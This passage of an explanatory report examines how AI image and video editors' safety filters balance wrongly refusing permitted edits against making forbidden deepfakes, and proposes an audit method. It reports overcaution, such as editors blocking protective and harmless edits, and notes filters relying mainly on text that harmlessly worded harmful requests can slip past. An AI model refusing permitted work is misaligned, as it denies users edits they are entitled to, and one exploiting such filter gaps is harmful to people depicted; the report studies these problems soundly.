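| Sora | Only people who had opted in through a cameo, such as Sam Altman |

Gemini had been one of the strictest products in the Tow Center's testing until Google released a new image generator that month. The results therefore cover a few weeks in autumn 2025 and are weak evidence of how the products behave now.

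The differences mostly reflect the companies' rules. Sora's refusals were correct under its opt-in rule, while ChatGPT had only an opt-out. If every realistic picture needs the depicted person's consent, all of Grok's pictures were misses. If a model should refuse only harm and deception, we would first need to know whether viewers could take the protest for a real event. The Tow Center uploaded no footage, and its test gives no error rate because it did not sort the pictures into permitted and forbidden ones.

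Simple requests are a poor measure of how many misses a determined user could cause. In the Tow Center's test, Sora refused to depict anyone without a cameo, but the detection company Reality Defender had made deepfakes with it within a day of its release.

In August 2026 Deadline reported on a study of Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's newest video model. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief on that report, states that the model was "successfully blocking" attempts to steal Hollywood's intellectual property. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports that the model had begun to block deepfakes of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt.

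The filters have plausibly improved. Film studios had objected when Seedance 2.0 produced copyrighted characters and the likenesses of well-known actors. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, has since confirmed that ByteDance took its feedback and added safeguards. But WorldPing's brief doesn't name the researchers or give the number of attempts, and "successfully" could mean that the filters blocked nine attempts out of ten or all of them.

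A model can block a high share of deepfakes and still wrongly refuse many harmless edits. In ByteDance's editing app CapCut, Seedance 2.0 blocked input images with real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. This stops harmless uses of selfies as well as deepfakes of Tom Cruise.

### Videos made from one picture

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an uploader's situation by having five models turn a starting picture into a video, following an instruction. Its 392 pairs of pictures and instructions cover ten kinds of harmful content, from violence to misuse of celebrities. The pictures and many of the instructions are meant to be harmless by themselves. In one example, the user supplies a picture of two presidential candidates and asks for them to hug.

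OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated how unsafe several frames of each video looked, and another model rated how well the video matched the instruction. Higher unsafety scores are worse, and higher quality scores are better. The table's celebrity columns cover requests about celebrities and politicians.

| Model | Unsafety, all categories | Quality, all categories | Unsafety, celebrities | Quality, celebrities |
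|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGen-XL (open) | 31.0 | 50.1 | 27.4 | 52.8 |
| CogVideoX (open) | 44.5 | 66.8 | 51.1 | 77.0 |
| Open-Sora-Plan (open) | 33.6 | 63.2 | 22.4 | 59.1 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 | 10.3 | 25.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 | 21.2 | 62.6 |

The two commercial models did better overall, and their filters rejected some of the requests. But a model can also get a low unsafety score by failing to carry out the instruction, so the score is not a miss rate. Runway's model had the lowest unsafety score for celebrities and by far the lowest quality. It struggled even with a harmless request to make a woman dance. CogVideoX followed instructions best and had the highest unsafety score.

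Kling and Open-Sora-Plan are a fairer comparison because their quality scores for celebrities were similar. Their unsafety scores were also nearly equal, at 21.2 and 22.4, which suggests that Kling's filter stopped few of these requests. Both companies have replaced the models tested, so current versions may do better or worse.

Ma and colleagues also tested two separate filters, one for the instruction and one for the picture. They failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories, and the instruction filter caught none of the original misinformation prompts. One would expect this when the harm comes from the combination of picture and instruction.

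All 392 requests in SafeGen-Bench are meant to produce a harmful video, so the benchmark cannot measure wrong refusals. It also defines harm broadly. It treats a video of a celebrity smoking as sensitive, though supporters of satire might permit such a video if it was obviously a joke.

### Edits of uploaded pictures

The best measurements of wrong refusals and misses for uploaded material concern still images. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as a request for better quality. Three were protective and asked the system to obscure or anonymise something sensitive. The other three asked it to amplify or spread harmful content.

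They sent all 5,940 combinations to image editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table shows the share that each service blocked.

| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen, Alibaba's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral edit | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe picture, protective edit | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe picture, protective edit | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral edit | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
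| Safe picture, harmful edit | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful edit | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Yang and colleagues count any block in the first three rows as a wrong refusal. On average, Gemini wrongly blocked 14.0% of these requests and GPT Image 11.5%. Requests for protective edits of unsafe pictures raise these averages considerably. About one in five requests to hide the violent part of a photo was blocked, although the edit would have made the picture less harmful.

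The safe pictures were not typical uploads either, because they came from sensitive categories such as violence, sexual content and politics. When Yang and colleagues tested 200 everyday photos from another collection, Gemini wrongly blocked only 3.6% of the edits. A user editing holiday photos should therefore be wrongly refused less often than 14.0% of the time.

Gemini returned a picture for 12.9% of the harmful edit requests, and GPT Image for 18.4%. These figures are upper limits on the miss rates, because the study did not record whether the pictures were harmful, and a system might have left out the harmful part without saying so.

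Gemini and GPT Image blocked harmful edits at almost the same rate whether the picture was safe or unsafe, with differences of 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points respectively. The picture mattered more when the instruction was neutral, but both systems still allowed about three quarters of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. The filters evidently relied mainly on the text. A video filter that worked this way would often miss harmful edits with harmless wording, such as a request to make a phone invisible in footage of a crash.

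Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a system should block neutral edits of unsafe pictures. They score a block as a success because they consider it inappropriate to improve, for example, a sexual picture. Under the same scoring, a tool would also succeed by refusing to brighten a journalist's footage of a police officer hitting a man.

GPT Image allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. The picture influenced decisions most in the sexual content category, where Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. This is probably because developers have worked on detecting nudity for longer than on detecting other unsafe content.

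Yang and colleagues repeated failed requests up to three times, after which no errors remained for Gemini or GPT Image. Alibaba's service kept returning "Error code: 404" for some requests, mostly those with unsafe pictures, so these errors were probably refusals by a filter. When they ran a related open version of Qwen on their own computers, it blocked nothing. Most of the protection evidently came from the service around the model, and a user who runs the model at home doesn't have it.

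### The missing test with real footage

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure both how often video models refuse permitted edits to uploaded footage of real people and how often they make forbidden ones. Tests of editing quality start from existing videos. *IVEBench* (2025) uses openly licensed ones, and Wu and colleagues measured how well ten editors followed complex instructions. But these tests reward a model for carrying out an edit, regardless of whether it should have refused.

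The tests that examine safety use only still pictures. Ma and colleagues took some of their starting pictures from celebrity and YouTube videos, but kept only the first frame. Half of Yang and colleagues' pictures were AI-generated, so many of the people in them may not exist. Still pictures also have no sound, so they can't be used to test whether a filter detects changes to a speaker's words.

The lack of a test matters more as tools accept more footage. Seedance 2.5 takes up to ten video clips at once and lets users edit picture and sound at chosen moments, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

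Outside researchers have reason to avoid counting a filter's misses, because they would have to request forbidden edits of real people. Those requests could violate the provider's terms, and each miss would create a convincing fake. Using consenting actors could solve some of this, but a filter may treat an unknown actor differently from a senator.

The available numbers are therefore of little use for most of the ten sample requests. Sora 2's figures for sexual content using a person's likeness are the nearest evidence on undressing an acquaintance. The colour grade and the astronaut suit appear in complaints, but without an error rate. No tool has a measured rate of either error for the Spanish dub, the birthday joke or the forged resignation.

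## How to measure both kinds of error

Testers have to send a video tool both permitted and forbidden requests with real footage to find out how often it wrongly refuses a Spanish dub or produces a fake video of someone resigning. A provider or an outside auditor could run the test proposed here.

An outside auditor would be more credible than the provider, which can choose tests that its filters are likely to pass. The UK government set a precedent in child protection when it funded five prototypes for keeping children safe on encrypted messaging services and asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on online harm, to evaluate them. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* calls this the first independent, public evaluation of its kind that the centre knows of. An auditor of video tools would need the provider's written permission, because the provider could otherwise close the test accounts for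 making forbidden requests.

### Actors and matched pairs

Suppose an auditor hires 120 adult actors, and each records five short scenes, such as a speech, a street march or a conversation in a kitchen, for a total of 600 clips. The actors agree in writing to every edit in the test, including the embarrassing ones, so nobody is wronged if the tool makes an edit it should have refused. The tool gets no record of this agreement unless a test calls for one, so its filters have to treat each clip as footage of someone who may not have consented.

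Each clip goes into a matched pair of requests that differ in a single fact, and that fact makes one request permitted and the other forbidden.

| Fact that differs | What stays the same | Permitted request | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Clip of a march | A protester waves a flag | The same protester throws a stone |
| Consent record | Clip and instruction | A birthday joke that the friend has approved | The same joke without approval |
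| Plausibility | Senator and rally | She withdraws to become queen of the moon | She withdraws for family reasons |
| Clip | Instruction to make a phone invisible | An advertisement | Dashcam footage just before a crash |

If the permitted requests were all for holiday videos and the forbidden ones all for political rallies, a filter could get a perfect score by blocking every rally. In a matched pair, both requests use footage of the same rally, so the filter has to respond to the fact that makes one of them forbidden. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to separate the effects of wording and footage in models that answer questions about videos.

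The auditor can also measure the share of pairs in which the tool blocks only the forbidden request. If recall and the pass rate are both 80%, this share can range from 60%, if misses and wrong refusals never fall in the same pair, to 80%, if they always do. At 80%, the tool allows the forbidden request and blocks the permitted one in the remaining fifth of pairs.

If the tool accepts an uploader's statement that the person shown has consented, the test of consent needs a third request, in which the uploader falsely says the friend has agreed to the joke. Making that edit is a miss if the policy requires actual consent.

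For every request, the auditor records whether the tool made the edit, refused it, returned something harmless instead or failed for technical reasons. A filter's recall, the share of forbidden pictures it catches, can fall even when the model produces fewer of them. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, the filters caught 96.1% of forbidden pictures in standard mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it generates an image. But thinking mode produced a forbidden picture in only 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in standard mode, so about 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes.

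Returning a harmless substitute for the requested edit is a good result when the request is forbidden, but not when it is permitted. For example, a lecturer who asks for a Spanish dub and gets the English original back still doesn't have the dub, even though the model didn't refuse.

### Public figures and sexualised edits

The provider can make the filters treat some of the actors as politicians by adding those actors to a test copy of its list of public figures, with a fictional party and office. But a model may also have learned from its training data what real senators look like and stand for, and it has learned nothing similar about the actors.

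The auditor can therefore also request harmless edits, such as warmer colours or an obvious parody, to footage of real public figures. If the tool refuses these edits far more often for senators than for actors who play senators, the results for the actors do not carry over to real public figures.

The false withdrawal of a real senator is riskier to test. A few serving or retired politicians might agree to take part. Otherwise, the auditor could use a closed copy of the tool that doesn't allow downloads. Raters would watch the result on the provider's machines, and the provider would delete it afterwards. The published report would describe the request in general terms and give the tool's decision, but leave out the clip. Closed systems can leak, so the auditor should make as few of these clips as possible.

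Adult performers could consent to a test of sexualised edits under the same conditions. Nobody should request such edits of children, even for a test. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* promises thorough testing only "to the extent legally permissible". *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes another method. OpenAI evaluated a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images, released in November 2026, on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An auditor without such a partner can still measure wrong refusals, for example by asking for warmer colours in a child's birthday video with the parents' consent.

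### Labels and disputed cases

Five raters independently label each request as permitted or forbidden under a written policy. They get the original clip, the instruction, the consent record and a description of the intended result. They don't learn what the tool decided, because that might influence them.

The raters first label the requests under the provider's own rules, to check whether the filters do what the company intends. They can then label the same requests under the other views of which edits to refuse. Scoring the same decisions under each policy separates the problems caused by a strict rule from those caused by a bad filter.

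Raters can agree often just because most requests are harmless. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark 5% of ordinary requests as forbidden, they would agree on 90.5% of requests by chance. If they agree on 92%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.16. In a test where each rater marks half of the requests as forbidden, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 92% gives a κ of 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to five raters.

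A case is settled if at least four of the five raters agree. The auditor should score the remaining cases separately, because they can change the result substantially. Suppose the raters settle 450 requests as permitted and 450 as forbidden, and disagree on another 100. If the tool blocks 18 of the settled permitted requests, its wrong-refusal rate is 4.0%. If it also blocks 60 of the disputed requests, and the auditor counts all 100 disputed requests as permitted, the rate rises to 78 out of 550, or 14.2%. A gap this wide suggests that the policy is unclear, and a better filter would not close it.

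AI models can label far more clips than people can. OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT Images 2.0 made ten judgements and used the consensus. But ten judgements by one model share that model's systematic errors, so they can't replace raters with different backgrounds. If the grader resembles the filter, both may miss the same forbidden clips, and the filter's recall will look too high. Human raters should therefore check a random sample of the clips the grader labelled, including those it labelled harmless.

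### How many tests are enough

Suppose the tool blocks all 600 forbidden requests. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − m)⁶⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when m is about 0.5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.5%, but not that it is zero. At 0.5%, a tool that receives 10,000 forbidden requests would make about 50 of the edits.

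As a rule of thumb, if there are no misses in n tests, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. Getting that limit down to 0.1% takes around 3,000 tests. If the 600 pairs are divided equally among the four types in the table, each type has only 150, so the limit for a type with no misses is about 2%.

These limits are valid only if the tests are independent, but each actor appears in five clips. A filter that transcribes one actor's accent badly may fail on all five. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tests per actor and ρ measures how alike the results for one actor are, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of 0.3, the 600 tests give about as much information as 273 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.1%. Hiring 600 actors for one scene each would avoid the problem but cost more.

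Repeating a request adds even less information. In thinking mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts again, for a total of 6,944 attempts. The filters missed 58 of 464 forbidden pictures. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 16% for the miss rate, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of those pictures came from the same prompts. In standard mode, the filters missed 27 of 685, with an interval of about 2.7% to 5.7%. Readers can calculate these intervals only because OpenAI published the counts, which it did not do for Sora 2.

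Filters change often, so the auditor has to repeat the test after major updates. Running the old and new versions on the same requests makes small changes easier to detect. McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the two versions differ. Suppose an update wrongly blocks 12 permitted edits that the old filter allowed, and allows 3 that the old filter blocked. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

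OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) uses this test to compare two new image models with the previous version. A forbidden picture appeared on screen for 1.64% of test prompts with the old version and 1.09% with the better new model, but this difference was not statistically significant. Other differences were significant, but OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for the number, and up to three would look significant by chance alone.

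The card also shows why an auditor should publish more than one percentage. Of the prompts about wrongdoing such as crime, 2.86% ended with a forbidden picture. The model responded to 86.9% with a safe picture and the filters blocked another 10.2%, so the filters stopped only about 78% of the prompts that did not lead to a safe picture. The card gives no rate of wrong refusals, so a system that refused every request would get a perfect score on the card's measure of misses.

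### What the rates mean for a million requests

A filter with high recall and a high pass rate can still block more permitted requests than forbidden ones. For sexual videos with a likeness in Sora 2, OpenAI reported a recall of 98.4% and a pass rate of 97.6%. If an editing tool with the same rates received a million requests, 1% of them forbidden, it would block 9,840 of the 10,000 forbidden requests and miss 160. It would also wrongly block 23,760 of the 990,000 permitted requests, or 2.4%.

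Precision is the share of blocked requests that were in fact forbidden. If π is the share of all requests that are forbidden, r the recall and w the wrong-refusal rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)w)

In this example it is 9,840 out of 33,600, or about 29%. The result depends heavily on how common forbidden requests are.

| Share of requests forbidden | Misses | Permitted edits blocked | Precision |
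|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 21,600 | 82% |
| 1% | 160 | 23,760 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 23,976 | 4% |

If 0.1% of requests are forbidden, about 24 of every 25 blocked requests are ones the policy allows. A provider that suspended accounts after a single block would then mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. Catching every forbidden request would barely change this, but cutting wrong refusals to a tenth would raise precision, the share of blocked requests that are actually forbidden, from 4% to 29%.

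The example illustrates the arithmetic but is not an estimate for any real tool, because ordinary requests are usually easier to judge than test prompts. Gemini, for instance, wrongly blocked far fewer edits of everyday photos than of the sensitive pictures that Yang and colleagues mainly used. If a video tool wrongly blocked only 0.5% of ordinary permitted requests, the number of wrongly blocked requests in the million would fall from 23,760 to 4,950, and precision would rise to about 67%.

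Recall can also be higher or lower in practice than in a test. Testers may write harder forbidden requests than most users do, but some users keep trying after a refusal. Results can change between tests too. In OpenAI's April test, ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode let through a forbidden picture for 0.9% of prompts, but the figure for the same product in the September card is 1.64%. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed. In both cards, OpenAI warns that its adversarial prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

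### When blocking costs less than allowing

A precision of 4% doesn't necessarily mean that the filter is too strict, since some misses do far more damage than a wrong refusal. Let F be the cost of a wrong refusal, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that a request is forbidden. Blocking does harm only if the request was permitted, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Allowing does harm only if the request was forbidden, so its expected cost is pM. Blocking is cheaper when

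pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does fifty times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the provider should block every request with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being forbidden. If 0.1% of all requests are forbidden, 4% of the requests the filter blocks are violations, so blocking them as a group is worthwhile. If only 0.01% were forbidden, 0.4% of blocked requests would be violations, and the filter would do more harm than good.

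Different edits need different ratios. If secretly undressing an acquaintance is a thousand times as bad as a wrong refusal, the limit is 0.1%. If an unapproved birthday joke is five times as bad, the limit is about 17%.

Choosing the ratio is a moral judgement, because F falls mainly on the uploader and M on other people. Someone who thinks the depicted person should decide will set M high for an edit that person didn't approve, even if nobody believes the footage is real. Someone who would refuse only harmful or deceptive edits will set M near zero for an obvious parody.

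An auditor can work out a provider's ratio from the requests just above the cut-off for refusal, even if the provider has never stated one. If one in ten of those requests is forbidden, the provider is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. Publishing the ratio would let people debate it directly.

The rule needs the probability that a request is forbidden, and a classifier's score usually isn't that probability. Suppose that in a test where half of the requests are forbidden, 60% of those scoring 0.6 are forbidden, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In traffic where only 1% of requests are forbidden, the odds for the same score are 99 times lower, and the probability is only about 1.5%. If the provider's limit is 2%, it should allow these requests, even though most requests with that score were forbidden in the test. To set the cut-off, the provider therefore needs labelled requests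 from its own traffic, grouped by score.

The tool can also ask the depicted person to approve the edit. Suppose this check always gives the right answer but does a fifth as much harm as a wrong refusal, because it takes time. With M still fifty times F, the check does less expected harm than allowing when p is above 0.4%, and less than blocking when p is below 80%. The tool would then send most doubtful speech edits of private people to the person shown instead of refusing them automatically. The check is much less useful for a parody of a senator, whose disapproval would not make the edit forbidden.

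### Live traffic and appeals

Wrong refusals are fairly easy to measure in live traffic. In the example with 1% forbidden, the tool blocks 33,600 requests. Raters who examine a random 400 of them can estimate precision to within about 4.5 percentage points. The raters would watch other people's home videos, so the provider should tell users about the review, keep the sample small and delete the copies.

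Misses are much harder to find, because the 160 forbidden edits are among 966,400 that the tool allowed. A random sample of 6,000 would contain one on average. A better plan is to review a larger share of the clips that scored just below the cut-off. If reviewers check one in ten of those and one in a thousand of the rest, each miss they find in the first group counts as 10 and each miss in the second counts as 1,000.

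Even this leaves much uncertainty. If reviewers find nine misses near the cut-off and none among 960 other clips, the estimate is 90 misses. But those 960 clips represent 960,000, and finding no misses in the sample is consistent with up to about 3,000 in the larger group. An auditor can supplement the sample by submitting the actors' forbidden requests through ordinary accounts, so that the filters handle them like any other upload.

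Comparing two filters on the same uploads is easier, because nobody needs to know the total number of forbidden images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its new child-safety classifier with the old tool on images people had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. Images flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the old tool. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

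Results from different companies are hard to compare. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal, an early user of the classifier, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, another early user, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That ban rate isn't necessarily the classifier's precision, because a company may have other reasons for not banning someone. The two companies' users may also upload very different material.

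Appeals help find wrong refusals but can't show what share of all refusals are wrong. People who know they asked for something forbidden seldom appeal, and others give up because they don't speak the language of the form. So if reviewers reverse 60 of 100 appealed refusals, the error rate across all refusals may not be 60%. The provider can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. It should also publish how long appeals take, because a lecturer gains little from a dub that arrives a week after the lecture.

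Complaints from people depicted in the footage help measure misses, which are edits the model should have refused but made. The provider should accept complaints from people without an account and count the complaints by type of edit.

### Skin tone, age and language

Overall recall can hide large differences between groups. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI's child-safety classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as showing Black people about two and a half to four times as often. The problem is probably not limited to OpenAI, since Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that existing detection tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

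Wrong refusals may follow a different pattern. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three classifiers for sexual and other images unsuitable for the workplace wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes with younger people and people with lighter skin. A classifier that gives lower scores to pictures of people with darker skin would produce fewer wrong refusals for them but more misses. The two studies examined different classifiers, so they don't prove that this happens, but because it could, an auditor has to report both errors for each group.

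To compare groups, an auditor can film actors with different skin tones performing the same scene in the same light, then submit each clip with the same edit instruction. A graded scale of skin tones works better than racial categories because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. The auditor should also hire adults who look young and can prove their age, since filters may mistake them for children.

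The test should cover several languages, with native speakers translating each instruction and the actors repeating their speeches in each language. A filter that relies on a poor transcript might miss a forged resignation in Catalan that it would block in English.

Small gaps take far more requests to detect than large ones. By the usual approximation, a test needs about 54 forbidden requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between recall of 61.3% and 84.5%. For the same chance of detecting the difference between wrong-refusal rates of 2% and 4%, it needs over 1,100 permitted requests per group. The 600 pairs are enough to find a failure as serious as the one in OpenAI's classifier, but not a small, persistent disadvantage.

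### Refusals by region

If the auditor counts Google's regional limits on Gemini Omni as wrong refusals, the wrong-refusal rate in Paris is 100%. Leaving Paris out of the audit hides that users there can't edit uploaded footage of real people at all.

Reporting two separate figures solves this. Suppose people make a million permitted requests, 200,000 of them from places where the function is off, and the filters wrongly block 2.4% of the rest. The filters then block 19,200 edits, and adding the regional limits brings the total to 219,200, or about 22%. The 2.4% measures how well the filters work, and the 22% measures how often users are blocked. The 22% is probably an underestimate, because people who know that a function is off don't ask for it.

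The auditor should send the same requests from accounts in each region and record the reason for every refusal. Filters can differ between regions even where the function is available, and a single worldwide rate would not reveal this.

### Two precedents for publishing the results

In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model works and performs, for its child-safety classifier. The card has sections on tests with stored data, tests on live uploads, demographic differences and known limitations. ROOST, which makes free safety software, calls it the first model card for any classifier of this kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). According to ROOST, the card reports that results are weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video. It also explains why precision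 on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

ROOST is not neutral, since its software supported the classifier from the first day and one of Rodriguez's co-authors works there. But the card contains information a company might prefer to hide. Rodriguez and colleagues write that fear of criticism and liability discourages such disclosures. They credit OpenAI for revealing the racial gap and expect it to investigate the causes and improve. Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers have published no comparable cards.

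Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) includes a measure of the opposite error, called "unjustified refusals", for a model that produces text. An automated test measures how well the model responds to borderline prompts while remaining safe. Listing this result next to the safety results shows whether a model became safer merely by refusing more.

Google's result is hard to use as reported. The card gives only a change of −10.4% from an older model, so the refusal rate might have fallen from 12% to 1.6% or from 60% to 49.6%. It is also unclear from the wording whether the change means fewer refusals, which would be an improvement, or a lower ability to respond, which would not. Google uses green and red to show whether a change is good or bad. It also warns that it has changed its tests, so readers cannot combine the figure with those on earlier cards.

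A report on video edits could combine the strengths of both cards.

| What to publish | OpenAI's child-safety card | Google's text-model card | Proposal for video edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Recall | Change in safety scores | Number, rate and interval for each kind of edit |
| Wrong refusals | Precision | Change against an older model | Number, rate and interval for each kind of edit |
| Groups | Age, race and sex | Several languages, for safety only | Skin tone, age, language and region, for both errors |
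| Live traffic | Tested on uploads | Not in the published scores | Random samples of blocked and allowed edits, with appeals |
| Unclear cases | Known limitations | Manual review of flagged results | Rater agreement and a separate score for disputed requests |

The auditor should keep the full set of test requests private so that providers can't train their filters on it. The auditor can publish a few harmless examples of each type and replace part of the set every year.

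Providers may still prefer to publish only the results that make them look good. ROOST's review software, Coop, makes omissions visible by showing a model card for every outside tool connected to it, even if the fields are empty. A public list of video editors could do the same, leaving the wrong-refusal field blank for any company that reports only its recall.
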